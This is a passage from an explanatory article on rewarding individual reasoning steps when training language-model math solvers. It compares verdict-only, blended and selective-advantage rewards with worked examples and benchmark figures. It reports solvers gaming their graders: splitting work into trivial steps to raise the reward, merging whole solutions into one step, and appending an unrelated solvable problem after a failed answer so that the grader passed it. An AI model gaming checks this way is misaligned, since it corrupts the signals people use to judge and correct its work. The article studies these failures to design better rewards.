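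|---|---|---|
| One step of three correct, verdict Yes | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| One step of three correct, verdict No | 0 | 0.13 |
| All three steps correct, verdict Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The blend lowers the reward for the inconsistent pass, but not enough to discourage the errors. The training method compares several solutions to the same problem and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely.

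Suppose the group has four solutions: the pens solution, which passes despite a step marked wrong, a flawless one that passes, and two that fail with one of three steps correct. The pens solution's advantage is 1 under the verdict-only reward and about 0.6 under the blend. Both are positive, so training makes every line of the solution more likely, including "12 × 3 = 38".

Rewards for whole solutions often reinforce wrong steps, even when the verdict is right about the answer. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, assessed every step in about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and a reward based on the answer would reinforce them. In solutions with a wrong answer, it would penalise the 49.9% of steps that were right. These figures are approximate, since the assessment found no wrong step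 in 18 of the solutions with a wrong answer and so probably missed some errors.

Rahman and colleagues' third method, selective advantage, uses the step labels to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce. If the solution's advantage is positive, it goes only to the steps marked correct, and if it is negative, only to the steps marked incorrect. All other steps get an advantage of zero.

When the grader inconsistently passes the pens solution, this method reinforces the addition in step 3 and leaves the two wrong products alone. If the verdict had been No, the method would have discouraged the two products and left the addition alone. So the solver no longer learns from an inconsistent pass to repeat its mistakes, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either.

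Across three mathematics benchmarks, the solver averaged 44.0% when trained with selective advantage, 41.13% with the verdict-only reward, and about 38% with a reward based on the known answers. The blend did worst of the step-based methods.

I wouldn't rely much on the 2.9-point gap between the first two. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the gap amounts to fewer than three extra problems. The main results give the verdict-only solver 85.4%, 30.0% and 20.0% on the same benchmarks, which averages 45.1%. The 41.13% must therefore come from a different evaluation or a different stage of training, and it differs from 45.1% by about 4 points, which is more than the gap.

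The type of grader made a bigger difference. Under the verdict-only reward, a grader that wrote reasons for its step labels led to 41.13%, one that wrote only labels and a verdict led to 34.0%, and one that wrote only a verdict led to 33.53%. Most of the gain seems to have come from the written reasons, since labels alone added only 0.47 points. If the verdict summarised the step labels, as Rahman and colleagues suggest, adding the labels should probably have helped more.

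### Splitting and merging steps

A solver trained on step labels can raise its reward by changing how it divides its work. Under the blended reward, the solver learned to break simple operations into many trivial steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later. If the pens solution opened with six harmless steps, such as "there are 12 pens at 3 pounds each", seven of its nine steps would be correct and its blended reward would rise from 0.73 to 0.91.

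The same thing happened with selective advantage without a penalty for extra steps. As the solutions got longer, the grader flagged few of their steps, so the method reinforced almost everything in a solution that passed.

A fourth method divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so a correct step earned 1 in a one-step solution but 0.1 in a ten-step solution. This led to the opposite behaviour, with the solver beginning to put its whole solution into a single step.

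The verdict-only reward avoids both problems, but the solver found a cruder way to exploit it. Before Rahman and colleagues added format checks, the solver learned to follow a failed solution with an unrelated problem it could solve. In one case, the solver got a walking-speed problem wrong, then correctly multiplied a matrix by −1/2, and the grader gave it full reward. The checks now require exactly one answer with nothing after it.

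Xie and colleagues reduced this kind of gaming by calculating one advantage from the final answer and adding a separate adjustment for each step, based on how it compares with the same-numbered step in other solutions. On one competition benchmark, this raised the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps to 46.7%, from 34.5% with a single rubric score for the whole solution. The share in which the solver kept rewriting and rechecking its work fell from 48.1% to 26.5%.

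Splitting and merging steps also distorts any count of inconsistent verdicts made during training. The grader has more chances to mark a step wrong and still pass the solution when there are 39 steps than when there is one. Developers who track the rate of inconsistent verdicts should therefore compare solutions with similar numbers of steps. Otherwise, the rate may fall only because the solver has started merging steps.
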